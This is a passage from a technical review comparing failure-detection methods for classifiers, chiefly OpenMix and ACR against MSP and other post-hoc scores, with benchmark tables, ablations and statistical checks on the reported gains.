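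The same example conflicts with the principle in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* that confidence should not increase when a modality is removed. When the two modalities disagree on a clip, removing the flow should raise confidence from 0.692 to 0.9. The association Liu and colleagues measured between degradation and errors may well be real, but neither theorem explains it.

### Can penalising degradation help?

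The two-action example also shows how penalising degradation could hide errors, the risk raised in the previous section. With its weight of 2.0 divided between two modalities, ACR adds confₖ − conf to the loss for each modality more confident than the fused classifier. If the video and flow classifiers keep their confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the fused confidence that minimises the cross-entropy plus the penalty on clips where they disagree rises from 0.692 to √0.692 ≈ 0.83. These clips still rank below those on which the modalities agree, but the gap halves.

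Liu and colleagues' reply, described in the previous section, is that cross-entropy stops the fused confidence from rising on errors, so the overconfident modality has to give way. The slopes partly support this. Suppose the fused prediction is wrong and has confidence p. Cross-entropy contributes p to the slope of its logit, and each modality that is more confident contributes −p(1 − p). The total is

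- p² if one modality is more confident, which always pushes the wrong logit down;
- p(2p − 1) if both are, which pushes it down only when p is above 0.5.

At ACR's chosen weight, cross-entropy therefore outweighs the penalty on confident errors, which worsen AURC the most. The penalty can still be the stronger term on hesitant errors, where it raises the wrong class's logit.

The other half of the reply, that the single modality's confidence falls, is only weakly true in the example. If the video classifier also trains with cross-entropy, the penalty lowers its confidence only from 0.90 to 0.87, and the fused confidence on conflicting clips stays at 0.83. The penalty is also weakest where a single modality is most overconfident. Its slope with respect to that modality's top logit is confₖ(1 − confₖ), which is 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99.

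Liu and colleagues' measurements are more favourable than the example. On HMDB51, the loss cut average fused confidence on errors from 0.80 to 0.63 and left it almost unchanged on correct predictions. One possible reason is that the example starts from a perfectly calibrated classifier, whereas the HMDB51 network was overconfident without the loss. Its average confidence was about 0.93, but it was right about 86% of the time.

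These averages show that the loss separated errors from correct predictions, but not that it did so through the single-modality classifiers. One test would be to stop the penalty from updating the single-modality confidences, so that it could only raise the fused confidence. If Liu and colleagues are right, most of the benefit should then disappear.

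## Benchmark comparisons with post-hoc scores

The theorems behind OpenMix and ACR don't show that synthetic failures resemble real errors, so the case for both methods depends on experiments. The basic experiment is to train one network normally and score it with MSP, train another on synthetic failures, and compare how well each ranks its own errors.

### Post-hoc scores and outlier exposure on CIFAR

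In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran the main comparison for images. They trained a ResNet110, a wide residual network and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reported the mean and standard deviation of three runs for each method. Each test set has 10,000 images.

They first applied several post-hoc scores to the ordinary networks. One of these is ODIN, an OOD detector that divides the logits by a constant called the temperature and slightly alters the image to raise the network's confidence. All the scores in this table use the same predictions, so they differ only in ranking:

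| Score (wide residual network) | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.1 | 30.2 | 88.5 | 56.6 |
| DOCTOR | 93.1 | 30.5 | 88.4 | 57.6 |
| MaxLogit | 90.6 | 37.0 | 85.6 | 61.6 |
| Energy | 90.5 | 39.1 | 85.1 | 64.2 |
| ODIN | 74.7 | 62.0 | 81.0 | 65.2 |

MSP also beat MaxLogit, energy and ODIN on the other two networks, and DOCTOR matched MSP throughout. More recent work has found MSP hard to beat even when the test set includes unknown classes. Li and colleagues report an AURC of 241 for MSP, 303 for MaxLogit and 356 for energy on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and similar-looking unknown objects.

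MSP is therefore the score that a training method has to beat, and outlier exposure failed to do so. The arrows in this table run from ordinary training to outlier exposure, with MSP as the score in both cases:

| Network | AURC | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.5 → 10.1 | 90.1 → 90.0 | 43.3 → 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 4.8 → 4.8 | 93.1 → 93.1 | 30.2 → 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.7 → 8.2 | 93.1 → 91.4 | 38.6 → 45.9 |
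| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 89.1 → 103.1 | 84.9 → 83.8 | 65.7 → 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual | 46.8 → 58.1 | 88.5 → 86.4 | 56.6 → 63.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66.1 → 87.0 | 86.2 → 84.3 | 62.8 → 70.4 |

The harm is clearest on CIFAR-100, where all three measures got worse on every network. Zhu and colleagues used the weight that Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended for OOD detection, so a smaller weight might do less damage.

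### What OpenMix gained

OpenMix did better than MSP on all six networks. The table also gives the lowest AURC possible at each network's accuracy, from the large-sample formula:

| Network | AURC | Lowest possible AURC | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.52 → 6.31 | 1.66 → 1.28 | 90.1 → 92.1 | 43.3 → 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 4.76 → 2.32 | 0.85 → 0.41 | 93.1 → 94.8 | 30.2 → 22.1 |
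| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.66 → 4.68 | 1.39 → 1.02 | 93.1 → 93.6 | 38.6 → 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 89.05 → 73.84 | 39.3 → 32.1 | 84.9 → 85.8 | 65.7 → 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual | 46.84 → 39.61 | 19.8 → 16.0 | 88.5 → 89.1 | 56.6 → 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66.11 → 53.83 | 28.9 → 23.9 | 86.2 → 87.5 | 62.8 → 62.2 |

The method performs best with the wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network made about 409 errors on the test set and accepted 123 of them at the FPR95 threshold. The OpenMix network made 284 and accepted 63. OpenMix therefore left about half as many errors undetected, partly because the network made fewer errors and partly because it ranked them better.

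With only three runs, chance could explain some of the smaller gains. For the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the usual t formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points for the drop in FPR95. For the other five networks, the interval includes zero. The AUROC results are more convincing, with intervals above zero for all but two of the six networks, DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and the wide residual network on CIFAR-100.

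### How much of the gain is accuracy

With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, OpenMix lowered AURC by 15.2 points. It also raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.8%. If both networks had ranked their errors perfectly, that accuracy gain alone would have lowered AURC by 7.3 points, nearly half of the improvement.

This calculation still understates the effect of accuracy, because E-AURC also tends to fall when errors become rarer. In the ordinary network, E-AURC was 22% of what random confidence scores would give. If the OpenMix network had only matched that 22%, its AURC would have been about 78. By this rougher estimate, accuracy accounts for 11 of the 15 points and better ranking for 4.

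AURC can improve even when ranking gets worse. On CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network, RegMixup lowered AURC from 4.76 to 3.36, while AUROC fell from 93.1 to 92.3. Accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.1%.

Differences in classifier accuracy also complicate the comparison with ConfidNet, the auxiliary network trained on real errors. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, Zhu and colleagues list an AURC of 108.5 for ConfidNet and 73.4 for OpenMix, but they took the ConfidNet figures from Corbière and colleagues' paper. The gap between AURC and E-AURC implies that the classifier in that paper was about 67% accurate, against 74% for the OpenMix network. AUROC was nearly the same for both methods, at 87.2 for ConfidNet and 87.5 for OpenMix, so most of OpenMix's apparent advantage in AURC comes from its more accurate classifier.

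Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenMix with a ResNet-50 on three ImageNet subsets, and it beat MSP on all of them. These tests suit the method well because the auxiliary photographs come from other ImageNet classes and are similar in kind to the training images.

### A rerun with stronger ordinary networks

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested OpenMix again while proposing a rival training method that needs no auxiliary images. They set aside a fifth of the test images for tuning and averaged three runs. Their version of MSP includes the small change to the image that ODIN uses. The arrows run from MSP on an ordinary network to OpenMix:

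| Network | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 97.55 → 97.12 | 4.43 → 2.01 | 89.8 → 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 96.40 → 95.39 | 5.09 → 5.96 | 92.4 → 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual | 82.44 → 83.32 | 50.40 → 34.39 | 86.7 → 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 76.79 → 75.31 | 76.65 → 71.79 | 84.6 → 86.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.20 → 76.98 | 69.69 → 65.53 | 86.4 → 86.7 |

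The result for the wide residual network on CIFAR-10 is good evidence for OpenMix. AURC more than halved even though accuracy fell slightly, so the gain must come from better ranking.

With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, OpenMix did worse than MSP. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary version of this network was 94.3% accurate, and OpenMix improved it. In Yan and Weng's, the ordinary version was 96.4% accurate, and OpenMix lowered its accuracy by a point. Some of OpenMix's original advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with ordinary networks that had room to improve.

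On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, OpenMix used 1.8 million auxiliary photographs of places and raised AUROC by only 0.3 points. AURC fell by 4.2 points. Accuracy also increased, which lowers the minimum possible AURC, and that effect alone explains about half of the drop.

Yan and Weng also tuned ODIN's temperature and the size of its image change on the held-out images to lower AURC. After this, ODIN was no longer the worst score. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, it had an AURC of 70.8 without retraining, about level with OpenMix's 71.8. OpenMix ranked its errors better, with an AUROC of 86.6 against 85.1, but its lower accuracy raised its AURC. On ImageNet, tuned ODIN and MSP gave identical results.

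Their FPR95 is the share of correct predictions rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of the errors. This differs from the definition used in this report's tables, so their figures can't be compared with Zhu and colleagues' figures.

### ACR on video and optical flow

Liu and colleagues compared ACR in 2026 with five post-hoc scores (MSP, DOCTOR, entropy, MaxLogit and energy) and with five other training methods, including OpenMix, RegMixup and A2D. Each classifier combined video with optical flow. The arrows run from MSP on an ordinary fused classifier to ACR:

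| Dataset | Accuracy | AURC | Lowest possible AURC | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 86.20 → 87.23 | 29.56 → 19.97 | 10.0 → 8.5 | 88.3 → 92.0 | 52.1 → 42.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 74.25 → 75.20 | 115.03 → 103.25 | 36.4 → 33.7 | 76.5 → 79.3 | 76.8 → 71.6 |
| HAC | 82.11 → 84.86 | 42.90 → 27.41 | 17.1 → 12.1 | 89.3 → 91.5 | 66.7 → 39.4 |
| Kinetics-600 | 81.24 → 81.45 | 46.29 → 41.85 | 18.8 → 18.4 | 87.3 → 89.0 | 61.3 → 55.9 |

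Accuracy explains less of the gain here than it did for OpenMix on CIFAR-100. On HMDB51, AURC fell by 9.6 points, and the lowest possible AURC fell by 1.5. By the rougher estimate, which also allows for the effect of accuracy on E-AURC, about 3 points of the gain come from accuracy and 7 from ranking. Accuracy rose most on HAC, where the drop in the lowest possible AURC accounts for 5 of 15.5 points.

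ACR had the lowest AURC and the highest AUROC on all four datasets, but its lead over the next-best method was sometimes tiny. On EPIC-Kitchens, RegMixup, a simpler method, ranked errors about as well as ACR, with an AUROC of 79.26 against 79.27. RegMixup's AURC was two points higher, but nearly all of that difference disappears after subtracting each method's minimum possible AURC.

OpenMix gave mixed results on these clips. It lowered AURC from 29.6 to 24.2 on HMDB51 and from 42.9 to 35.4 on HAC. But on Kinetics-600, the largest dataset, its AURC was 46.7, slightly worse than MSP's 46.3.

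### Counting the errors

The test sets are small enough to work out how many errors lie behind the percentages. On HAC, MSP's accuracy of 82.11% fits 179 correct predictions out of 218 clips, which leaves 39 errors. An FPR95 of 66.67% then means that MSP accepted 26 of them. The same reasoning gives the other counts:

| Dataset | Test clips | Errors accepted, MSP | Errors accepted, ACR | Drop in FPR95, in points (95% interval) |
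|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 877 | 63 of 121 | 47 of 112 | 10 (−3 to 22) |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 738 | 146 of 190 | 131 of 183 | 5 (−4 to 14) |
| HAC | 218 | 26 of 39 | 13 of 33 | 27 (4 to 47) |
| Kinetics-600 | 3,800 | 437 of 713 | 394 of 705 | 5 (0.3 to 10.5) |
| All four | 5,633 | 672 of 1,063 | 585 of 1,033 | 7 (2 to 11) |

The intervals treat the two classifiers' errors as separate random samples. The apparently large drop on HAC could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 47 points, and the data on HMDB51 and EPIC-Kitchens are consistent with no drop. The combined figure is stronger evidence of a drop, and ACR did better on every dataset, so the improvement is probably real but modest.

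Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they leave out variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each method, with no repeated runs or standard deviations. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across training runs of an ordinary DenseNet on CIFAR-10, even though that test set contained more than 500 errors, compared with fewer than 40 in HAC.

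The choice of baseline also matters on HAC. MSP had the highest FPR95 of the five post-hoc scores, while MaxLogit and energy accepted only 23 of the same 39 errors. But MSP had a higher AUROC, at 89.3 compared with about 85 for the other two. AUROC is more reliable on such a small test set, because a few clips near one threshold can change FPR95 this much.

### The 15-point headline gain

The ACR paper reports improvements over the best earlier methods of up to 9.58% in AURC, 1.63% in AUROC and 15.45% in FPR95. The 15.45% is the difference on HAC between OpenMix's FPR95 of 54.84% and ACR's 39.39%.

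OpenMix's reported FPR95 of 54.84% is impossible given its reported accuracy. An accuracy of 83.03% on 218 clips means 37 errors. Accepting 20 of them would give an FPR95 of 54.05%, and accepting 21 would give 56.76%. A rate of 54.84% does equal 17 out of 31, but 31 errors would mean an accuracy of 85.78%, higher than ACR's. The paper reports this same FPR95 and accuracy for Mixup on video and audio, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

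A few other baseline figures fail the same check, including the one for the correctness ranking loss on HAC, but the main results for MSP and ACR all pass. The mistake, if it is one, hardly changes the comparison, since the gain over OpenMix would be about 15 or 17 points with 37 errors. The uncertainty from the small test set matters far more, as the 95% interval for the difference between 17 of 31 errors and 13 of 33 runs from −9 to 37 points.

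The AURC figure of 9.58% is also easy to misread because it is the difference between two AURC values multiplied by 1,000 (108.07 and 98.49, on HAC with optical flow and audio). The average error rate along the curve fell by slightly less than one percentage point, or about 9% of its previous value.

### Other modalities and encoders

Liu and colleagues also tried ACR with other inputs and other networks. Again the arrows run from MSP to ACR:

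| Test | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAC, video and audio | 88.07 → 86.70 | 26.79 → 24.70 | 86.3 → 89.7 |
| HAC, optical flow and audio | 68.35 → 71.10 | 118.04 → 98.49 | 82.5 → 84.0 |
| HAC, all three | 87.16 → 89.45 | 20.99 → 15.09 | 91.4 → 92.3 |
| HMDB51, I3D and TSN encoders | 85.40 → 85.40 | 31.77 → 27.73 | 88.2 → 90.0 |
| Office-Home | 86.03 → 91.51 | 30.24 → 15.38 | 86.6 → 87.8 |

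The test with I3D and TSN, two older kinds of video network, gives the cleanest comparison because the ACR and MSP classifiers were equally accurate. ACR's AURC was 4 points lower than MSP's, entirely from better ranking, which is about half the 8-point drop in E-AURC with the original encoders. Each classifier made 128 errors, of which ACR accepted 66 and MSP accepted 75. The other training methods all had a higher AURC than MSP here, including OpenMix at 33.2, mainly because they made the classifier less accurate.

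The opposite happened on Office-Home, an image dataset in which Liu and colleagues treated artworks and ordinary photographs of the same class as two modalities. ACR halved AURC, but the number of errors also fell from 51 to 31, and AUROC rose by only 1.2 points. By the rougher estimate, higher accuracy explains 14 of the 15 points by which AURC fell. This result is therefore weak evidence that ACR improves error detection.

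On HAC with video and audio, ACR made the classifier less accurate but still lowered AURC, so the change in AURC understates how much the ranking improved. The lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy rose from 7.4 to 9.3, while E-AURC, the excess over that minimum, fell from 19.4 to 15.4.

On HAC, adding audio to an ordinary video-and-flow classifier lowered the AURC of MSP from 42.9 to 21.0, while ACR without audio reached only 27.4. AUROC was about the same, at 91.4 for MSP with audio and 91.5 for ACR without it. Using ACR with audio lowered AURC further, to 15.1. Where a third input is available, adding it may help as much as training on synthetic failures.

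The SemanticKITTI test uses street scenes recorded from a car and sets a different kind of task, in which the network combines camera images with LiDAR to label every point of a scene. ACR lowered AURC from 33.9 to 21.9, raised AUROC from 80.0 to 84.5 and cut FPR95 from 55.5% to 52.5%. Segmentation quality also improved, from 59.3% to 63.6% on a standard measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions. The minimum AURC can't be calculated from that measure because it doesn't give the share of points labelled correctly. The rise in AUROC is the largest in any of these tests, but Liu and colleagues compare ACR only with MSP here.

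### Vision-language models

OpenMix and ACR both train a classifier for a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model instead learns from images and their captions, and classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names, such as "a photo of a cat". Users can change these names without retraining. A learned reject class has no obvious place in such a list, and retraining a large model takes far more compute than calculating a post-hoc score.

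The simplest score for vision-language models measures how well the image matches the chosen class name relative to the others. Like MSP, it can be high even when the model is wrong. *ViLU* (2025) shows a photograph of an Eskimo dog that the model labels "Siberian husky" with a high score. Detectors trained only on visual features were also highly confident in this wrong label. *ViLU* attributes their limits to not modeling how the candidate class names relate to each other. The model is much more likely to mislabel an Eskimo dog when "Siberian husky" is also a candidate.

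*Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* argues on theoretical grounds that standard calibration, which adjusts confidence to match the actual chance of being right, makes correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. In an extreme case, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify any of its errors. The paper proposes a different calibration objective aimed at separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

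Both approaches work on the model's confidence without blending images or swapping features. The published experiments with OpenMix and ACR cover only classifiers with fixed classes, so the methods' gains over MSP may not carry over to vision-language models.

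## Experiments that remove or replace one component

OpenMix changes both the images and the labels that a network trains on, and ACR combines swapped features with a confidence penalty. Researchers use ablations to find out which parts produce the benchmark gains: they remove or replace one part of a method and retrain the network.

### Blending and the reject class in OpenMix

Zhu and colleagues tested the two parts of OpenMix separately on a ResNet110. One version kept the reject class but left the auxiliary photographs unblended, so a photograph of a teapot was labelled "reject". The other kept the blending but spread the reject class's share of the label evenly over the known classes. Outlier exposure uses neither part, since it trains on unblended photographs with a uniform target.

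| Auxiliary images | Target | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | none | 9.5 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| Unblended (outlier exposure) | uniform | 10.1 | 90.0 | 103.1 | 83.8 |
| Blended | uniform | 12.4 | 87.1 | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Unblended | reject class | 9.6 | 91.2 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Blended (OpenMix) | reject class | 6.3 | 92.1 | 73.8 | 85.8 |

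The effect of blending depends on the target. Blending lowered AUROC by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100 with a uniform target, which raises the logits of wrong classes, but raised it by 0.9 and 0.3 points with a reject class. The 0.3-point gain could easily be chance, since OpenMix's AUROC on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.22 across three runs. The comparison with outlier exposure is also inexact, because outlier exposure weights the auxiliary images half as heavily in the loss as OpenMix does.

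The reject class alone produced about half of OpenMix's AUROC gain on CIFAR-10 and two thirds of it on CIFAR-100, but it did not improve AURC on either dataset. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the reject class alone offers limited help, which is true for AURC but understates its effect on AUROC.

The two measures give conflicting results because the reject class alone made the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 71.4%, whereas OpenMix raised it to 75.8%. Adding blending to the reject class lowered AURC by 20 points, 13 of them because higher accuracy lowers the minimum possible AURC. On this dataset, blending therefore mostly improves accuracy, while the reject class accounts for most of the improvement in ranking errors. On CIFAR-10, blending clearly improves both.

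### Other ways of blending

OpenMix's pixel blend is only one way to combine a cat with a teapot. CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image onto the other, and Manifold Mixup blends their hidden features. Zhu and colleagues tried both in place of the pixel blend:

| Blending | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AURC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
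| Pixel blend | 94.98 | 6.31 | 92.09 | 75.77 | 73.84 | 85.83 |
| CutMix | 93.73 | 6.74 | 93.45 | 74.15 | 76.28 | 86.49 |
| Manifold Mixup | 95.21 | 5.67 | 92.46 | 76.13 | 71.71 | 85.83 |

All three blending methods beat MSP on AURC and AUROC, so OpenMix doesn't depend on one particular method. CutMix had the highest AUROC on both datasets but also the highest AURC, because its classifiers were the least accurate. Its AUROC may be higher because an image of one object partly hidden by another resembles a hard photograph more than two overlaid images do. The extra errors its classifiers made may also have been easy to detect, which alone would raise AUROC.

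### Noise instead of photographs

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the auxiliary photographs with artificial patterns, including Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is an independent random value. Blending with Gaussian noise still gave a notable improvement over ordinary training, although real photographs worked better.

This contrasts with outlier exposure, where Hendrycks and colleagues had no success with noisy images. In OpenMix, blending an image of a cat with noise produces a degraded picture of a cat, and its label becomes less certain as the noise gets stronger. The network can learn from this to be less confident when an object is faint or unclear.

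The noise result makes OpenMix more useful for medical scanners and other sensors that have no auxiliary dataset. It also shows that a synthetic failure can help without containing a second object. Zhu and colleagues think this supports their view that the benefit comes from training in sparsely populated regions between classes, but training on degraded images with softened labels would explain the result equally well.

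### Outliers that are too near or too far

OpenMix normally draws a new mixing weight λ for every blend. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues fixed λ at values from 0.1 to 0.9. A blend of a cat and a teapot is 10% cat at 0.1 and 90% cat at 0.9. As λ increased, failure detection first improved and then got worse, so the most useful blends were a moderate distance from the training images.

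The ablation results already suggest such a peak. At λ = 0 the blend would be a plain teapot labelled "reject", which corresponds to using the reject class alone. At λ = 1 it would be an ordinary cat labelled "cat", which corresponds to ordinary training. Both had a higher (worse) AURC than OpenMix.

Changing λ changes both the image and the label, so the curve can't show which one makes a blend useful. Varying the image while keeping the label at half "cat" and half "reject" could separate their effects.

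Han and Zhang found a different pattern when they trained their separate error detectors on images with speckle noise. Lighter noise worked better, and the two lightest levels gave almost the same result, with no clear sign that the noisy images were too similar to the originals. This may be because their labels record whether the classifier was right, so even a very lightly distorted image gets an accurate label, whereas OpenMix assigns some doubt to a blended image even when the original object is clear.

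### OpenMix on a better-optimised network

Zhu and colleagues also combined OpenMix with sharpness-aware minimisation and weight averaging, the two optimisation techniques that SURE uses. Neither technique needs synthetic failures. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Network | Measure | Ordinary training | OpenMix | Optimisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | AURC | 9.52 | 6.31 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
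| ResNet110 | AUROC | 90.1 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| Wide residual | AURC | 4.76 | 2.32 | 2.28 | 1.70 |
| Wide residual | AUROC | 93.1 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| DenseNet | AURC | 5.66 | 4.68 | 4.09 | 3.58 |
| DenseNet | AUROC | 93.1 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Better optimisation alone matched or beat OpenMix on every network. Adding OpenMix to the better optimisation changed AUROC by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. It also lowered AURC, but accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points, which probably explains most of the drop.

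OpenMix may still help at a strict threshold. Adding it to the optimised networks cut FPR95 from 39.4% to 30.4% on ResNet110 and from 25.2% to 18.8% on the wide residual network, though FPR95 barely changed on DenseNet. OpenMix also raised AUROC by 0.8 to 1.0 points when Zhu and colleagues added it to the correctness ranking loss. Its benefit therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe, and looks larger against a plainly trained network than against a well-optimised one.

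### The two parts of ACR

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of ACR on HMDB51 by training with the Adaptive Confidence Loss alone, with MFS alone and with both. The last column gives the errors accepted at the FPR95 threshold, worked out from the percentages and the 877 test clips:

| Training | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MSP) | 86.20 | 29.56 | 88.28 | 63 of 121 |
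| Adaptive Confidence Loss | 86.77 | 24.48 | 90.32 | 51 of 116 |
| MFS | 86.43 | 25.11 | 90.55 | 55 of 119 |
| Both | 87.23 | 19.97 | 92.02 | 47 of 112 |

The confidence loss alone lowered AURC by 5.1 points, MFS alone lowered it by 4.5, and the two together lowered it by 9.6. The combined reduction is about the sum of the separate ones, so neither component seems to make the other redundant. Accuracy changed little, so most of each gain comes from better ranking.

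About half of ACR's gain therefore doesn't involve synthetic failures. The confidence loss needs only the ordinary clips and a classifier for each modality. The test set is too small to show which part is better, and each version has only one result.

### What happens when noise replaces the swap

MFS damages some of an embedding's features and fills the gaps with features from another modality. To test whether the choice of filling matters, Liu and colleagues replaced MFS with random noise, which overwrites features with random values, with random drop, which sets them to zero, and with Feature Mixing.

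Their results compare each alternative with MSP, but the figures for MFS in this comparison are identical to those for the full ACR method. The other versions therefore seem to include the Adaptive Confidence Loss as well. If so, the right baseline is the confidence loss alone:

| Added to the confidence loss | AURC | AUROC | Change in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.48 | 90.32 | |
| Random noise | 24.86 | 90.82 | +0.38 |
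| Random drop | 22.80 | 91.24 | −1.68 |
| Feature Mixing | 21.79 | 91.33 | −2.69 |
| MFS | 19.97 | 92.02 | −4.51 |

On this reading, random noise does not improve AURC, although it raises AUROC slightly. Deleting features gives over a third of the benefit of MFS, and Feature Mixing gives 60%.

If the three alternatives did not include the confidence loss, they should be compared with MFS alone, which had an AURC of 25.11. All three, including random noise, would then have done better than MFS. The table supports swapping only if the confidence loss was present in every variant.

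Even then, MFS leads Feature Mixing by just 1.8 points of AURC. With 877 clips, moving one error from 178th place in the confidence ranking to last would lower AURC by that much. At the FPR95 threshold, Feature Mixing accepted 48 of 114 errors and MFS accepted 47 of 112.

Liu and colleagues also use this comparison as evidence for contiguous blocks, but the two methods differ in more than the positions they swap. A fair test of contiguity would use MFS's sizes and soft labels for both methods and change only the positions. It would also be useful to test MFS with a uniform target, because the choice of target mattered more than the blending in OpenMix.

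### Sensitivity to the settings

Liu and colleagues varied n_max, the largest number of features that MFS can swap, while leaving out the confidence loss:

| n_max | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping (MSP) | 86.20 | 29.56 | 88.28 |
| 128 | 86.66 | 29.08 | 88.27 |
| 256 | 86.43 | 25.11 | 90.55 |
| 512 | 85.97 | 25.34 | 90.98 |

At 128, the benefit of MFS almost disappears, although the paper describes performance as stable. AUROC is the same as for MSP, and the gain in accuracy alone could account for the small drop in AURC.

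The labels may explain this. With n_max at 128 and n_min at 32, an average swap replaces 80 features in each embedding, or under 4% of the total, yet its label gives the reject class a weight of 0.63. With n_max at 512, the average swap is more than three times as large, but the average reject weight is only 0.53. The smallest setting therefore gives the highest average reject weight to the clips that have changed least. These examples may be too similar to ordinary clips, like OpenMix's blends at high λ.

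Increasing the weight of the confidence loss, λ_acl, also improved AURC. With MFS and n_max at 256, AURC fell from 24.42 at a weight of 0.2 to 24.18 at 0.5, 23.11 at 1.0 and 19.97 at 2.0. More than half of the improvement came between the last two settings, and 2.0 was the highest value tested, so the best weight may be higher.

There is reason to expect a limit, because at a weight of 4.0 the penalty would be twice as strong as in the earlier calculation of slopes. When the fused prediction is wrong and both modalities are more confident than it is, cross-entropy would lower the fused confidence only above 0.75, compared with 0.5 at the current weight.

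The best settings in these tests give exactly the same HMDB51 result as the main benchmark, so the tests evidently used the same clips. If Liu and colleagues also used these results to choose the settings, ACR's lead on HMDB51 would be somewhat inflated. The results on the other datasets would be less affected.

### Do swapped features produce failures?

Liu and colleagues reported that original and swapped predictions agreed 99.2% of the time. At that rate, swapping would change about seven of the 877 predictions on the HMDB51 test set, where the ACR classifier gets 112 wrong. Confidence drops by an average of 0.1 after a swap, which is also small compared with the 0.33 gap in confidence between correct predictions and real errors on HMDB51 after training with the confidence loss.

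Liu and colleagues reply that MFS is a regulariser, a change to training that in this case discourages confident predictions when the modalities conflict. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that "synthetic failure" describes an example's purpose, and the claim that MFS works by exposing conflict still needs evidence. Random drop is some evidence against that claim, because it seems to help even though setting features to zero puts nothing from one modality into the other.

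Researchers could test this explanation with little extra work, because ACR already trains a separate classifier for each modality. They could divide the test errors into those where video and flow predict different actions and those where both predict the same wrong action. If MFS trains the network to detect conflict between modalities, most of its benefit should appear in the first group.

### Comparing synthetic failures with real ones

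*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) shows that high accuracy on synthetic examples does not guarantee high accuracy on real ones. If some real inputs lie where the generator never produces anything, a sufficiently flexible classifier trained on generated data can be almost perfect on that data and wrong on nearly all of those real inputs, even when the two sets of data are arbitrarily close together.

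A classifier deliberately designed to fail on real ImageNet photographs had an error rate of 99.25% on them, but at most 0.5% on generated versions. Among networks trained in the usual way, however, those that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones.

Odunlami and colleagues study generated images in general, but their work applies to MFS in two ways. First, a limit on how far a swap moves an embedding, such as the one Liu and colleagues proved for Feature Mixing, can't guarantee that the training carries over to real errors. Second, they assume that real and generated inputs follow the same labelling rule. MFS doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its labels depend on the size of the swap.

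A guarantee still holds for classifiers whose outputs change only gradually between similar inputs, but it weakens as more real inputs are far from the synthetic ones. For MFS, the corresponding question is how many real errors have embeddings near those of swapped clips, and whether the embeddings of correct predictions are just as near.

Researchers could test this without retraining the classifier. They would train a small detector to tell swapped embeddings from ordinary ones, then apply it to correctly and incorrectly classified held-out clips with similar MSP. If the detector scored the misclassified clips higher than the correct ones, swapped clips would share something with real errors that MSP misses, while an AUROC near 0.5 would mean they don't.

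In the closest published comparison, by Han and Zhang, training on adversarial images produced better error detectors than training on real held-out errors. But real errors were scarce on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 was 97% accurate, so the 70% of test images used to train the detector contained only about 210 errors. Attacks designed to cause mistakes probably supplied many more. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, since adversarial images also did best on ImageNet, where the same calculation gives over 8,000 real errors. However, only one of the nine test sets consisted of ordinary images, so average performance across them is a poor measure of how well the detectors find ordinary errors.

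Han and Zhang also found that graded targets help. When they did not train their detectors to match the classifier's probabilities, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.9% to 59.3%. A fair comparison of real and synthetic failures would therefore need the same kind of label for both.

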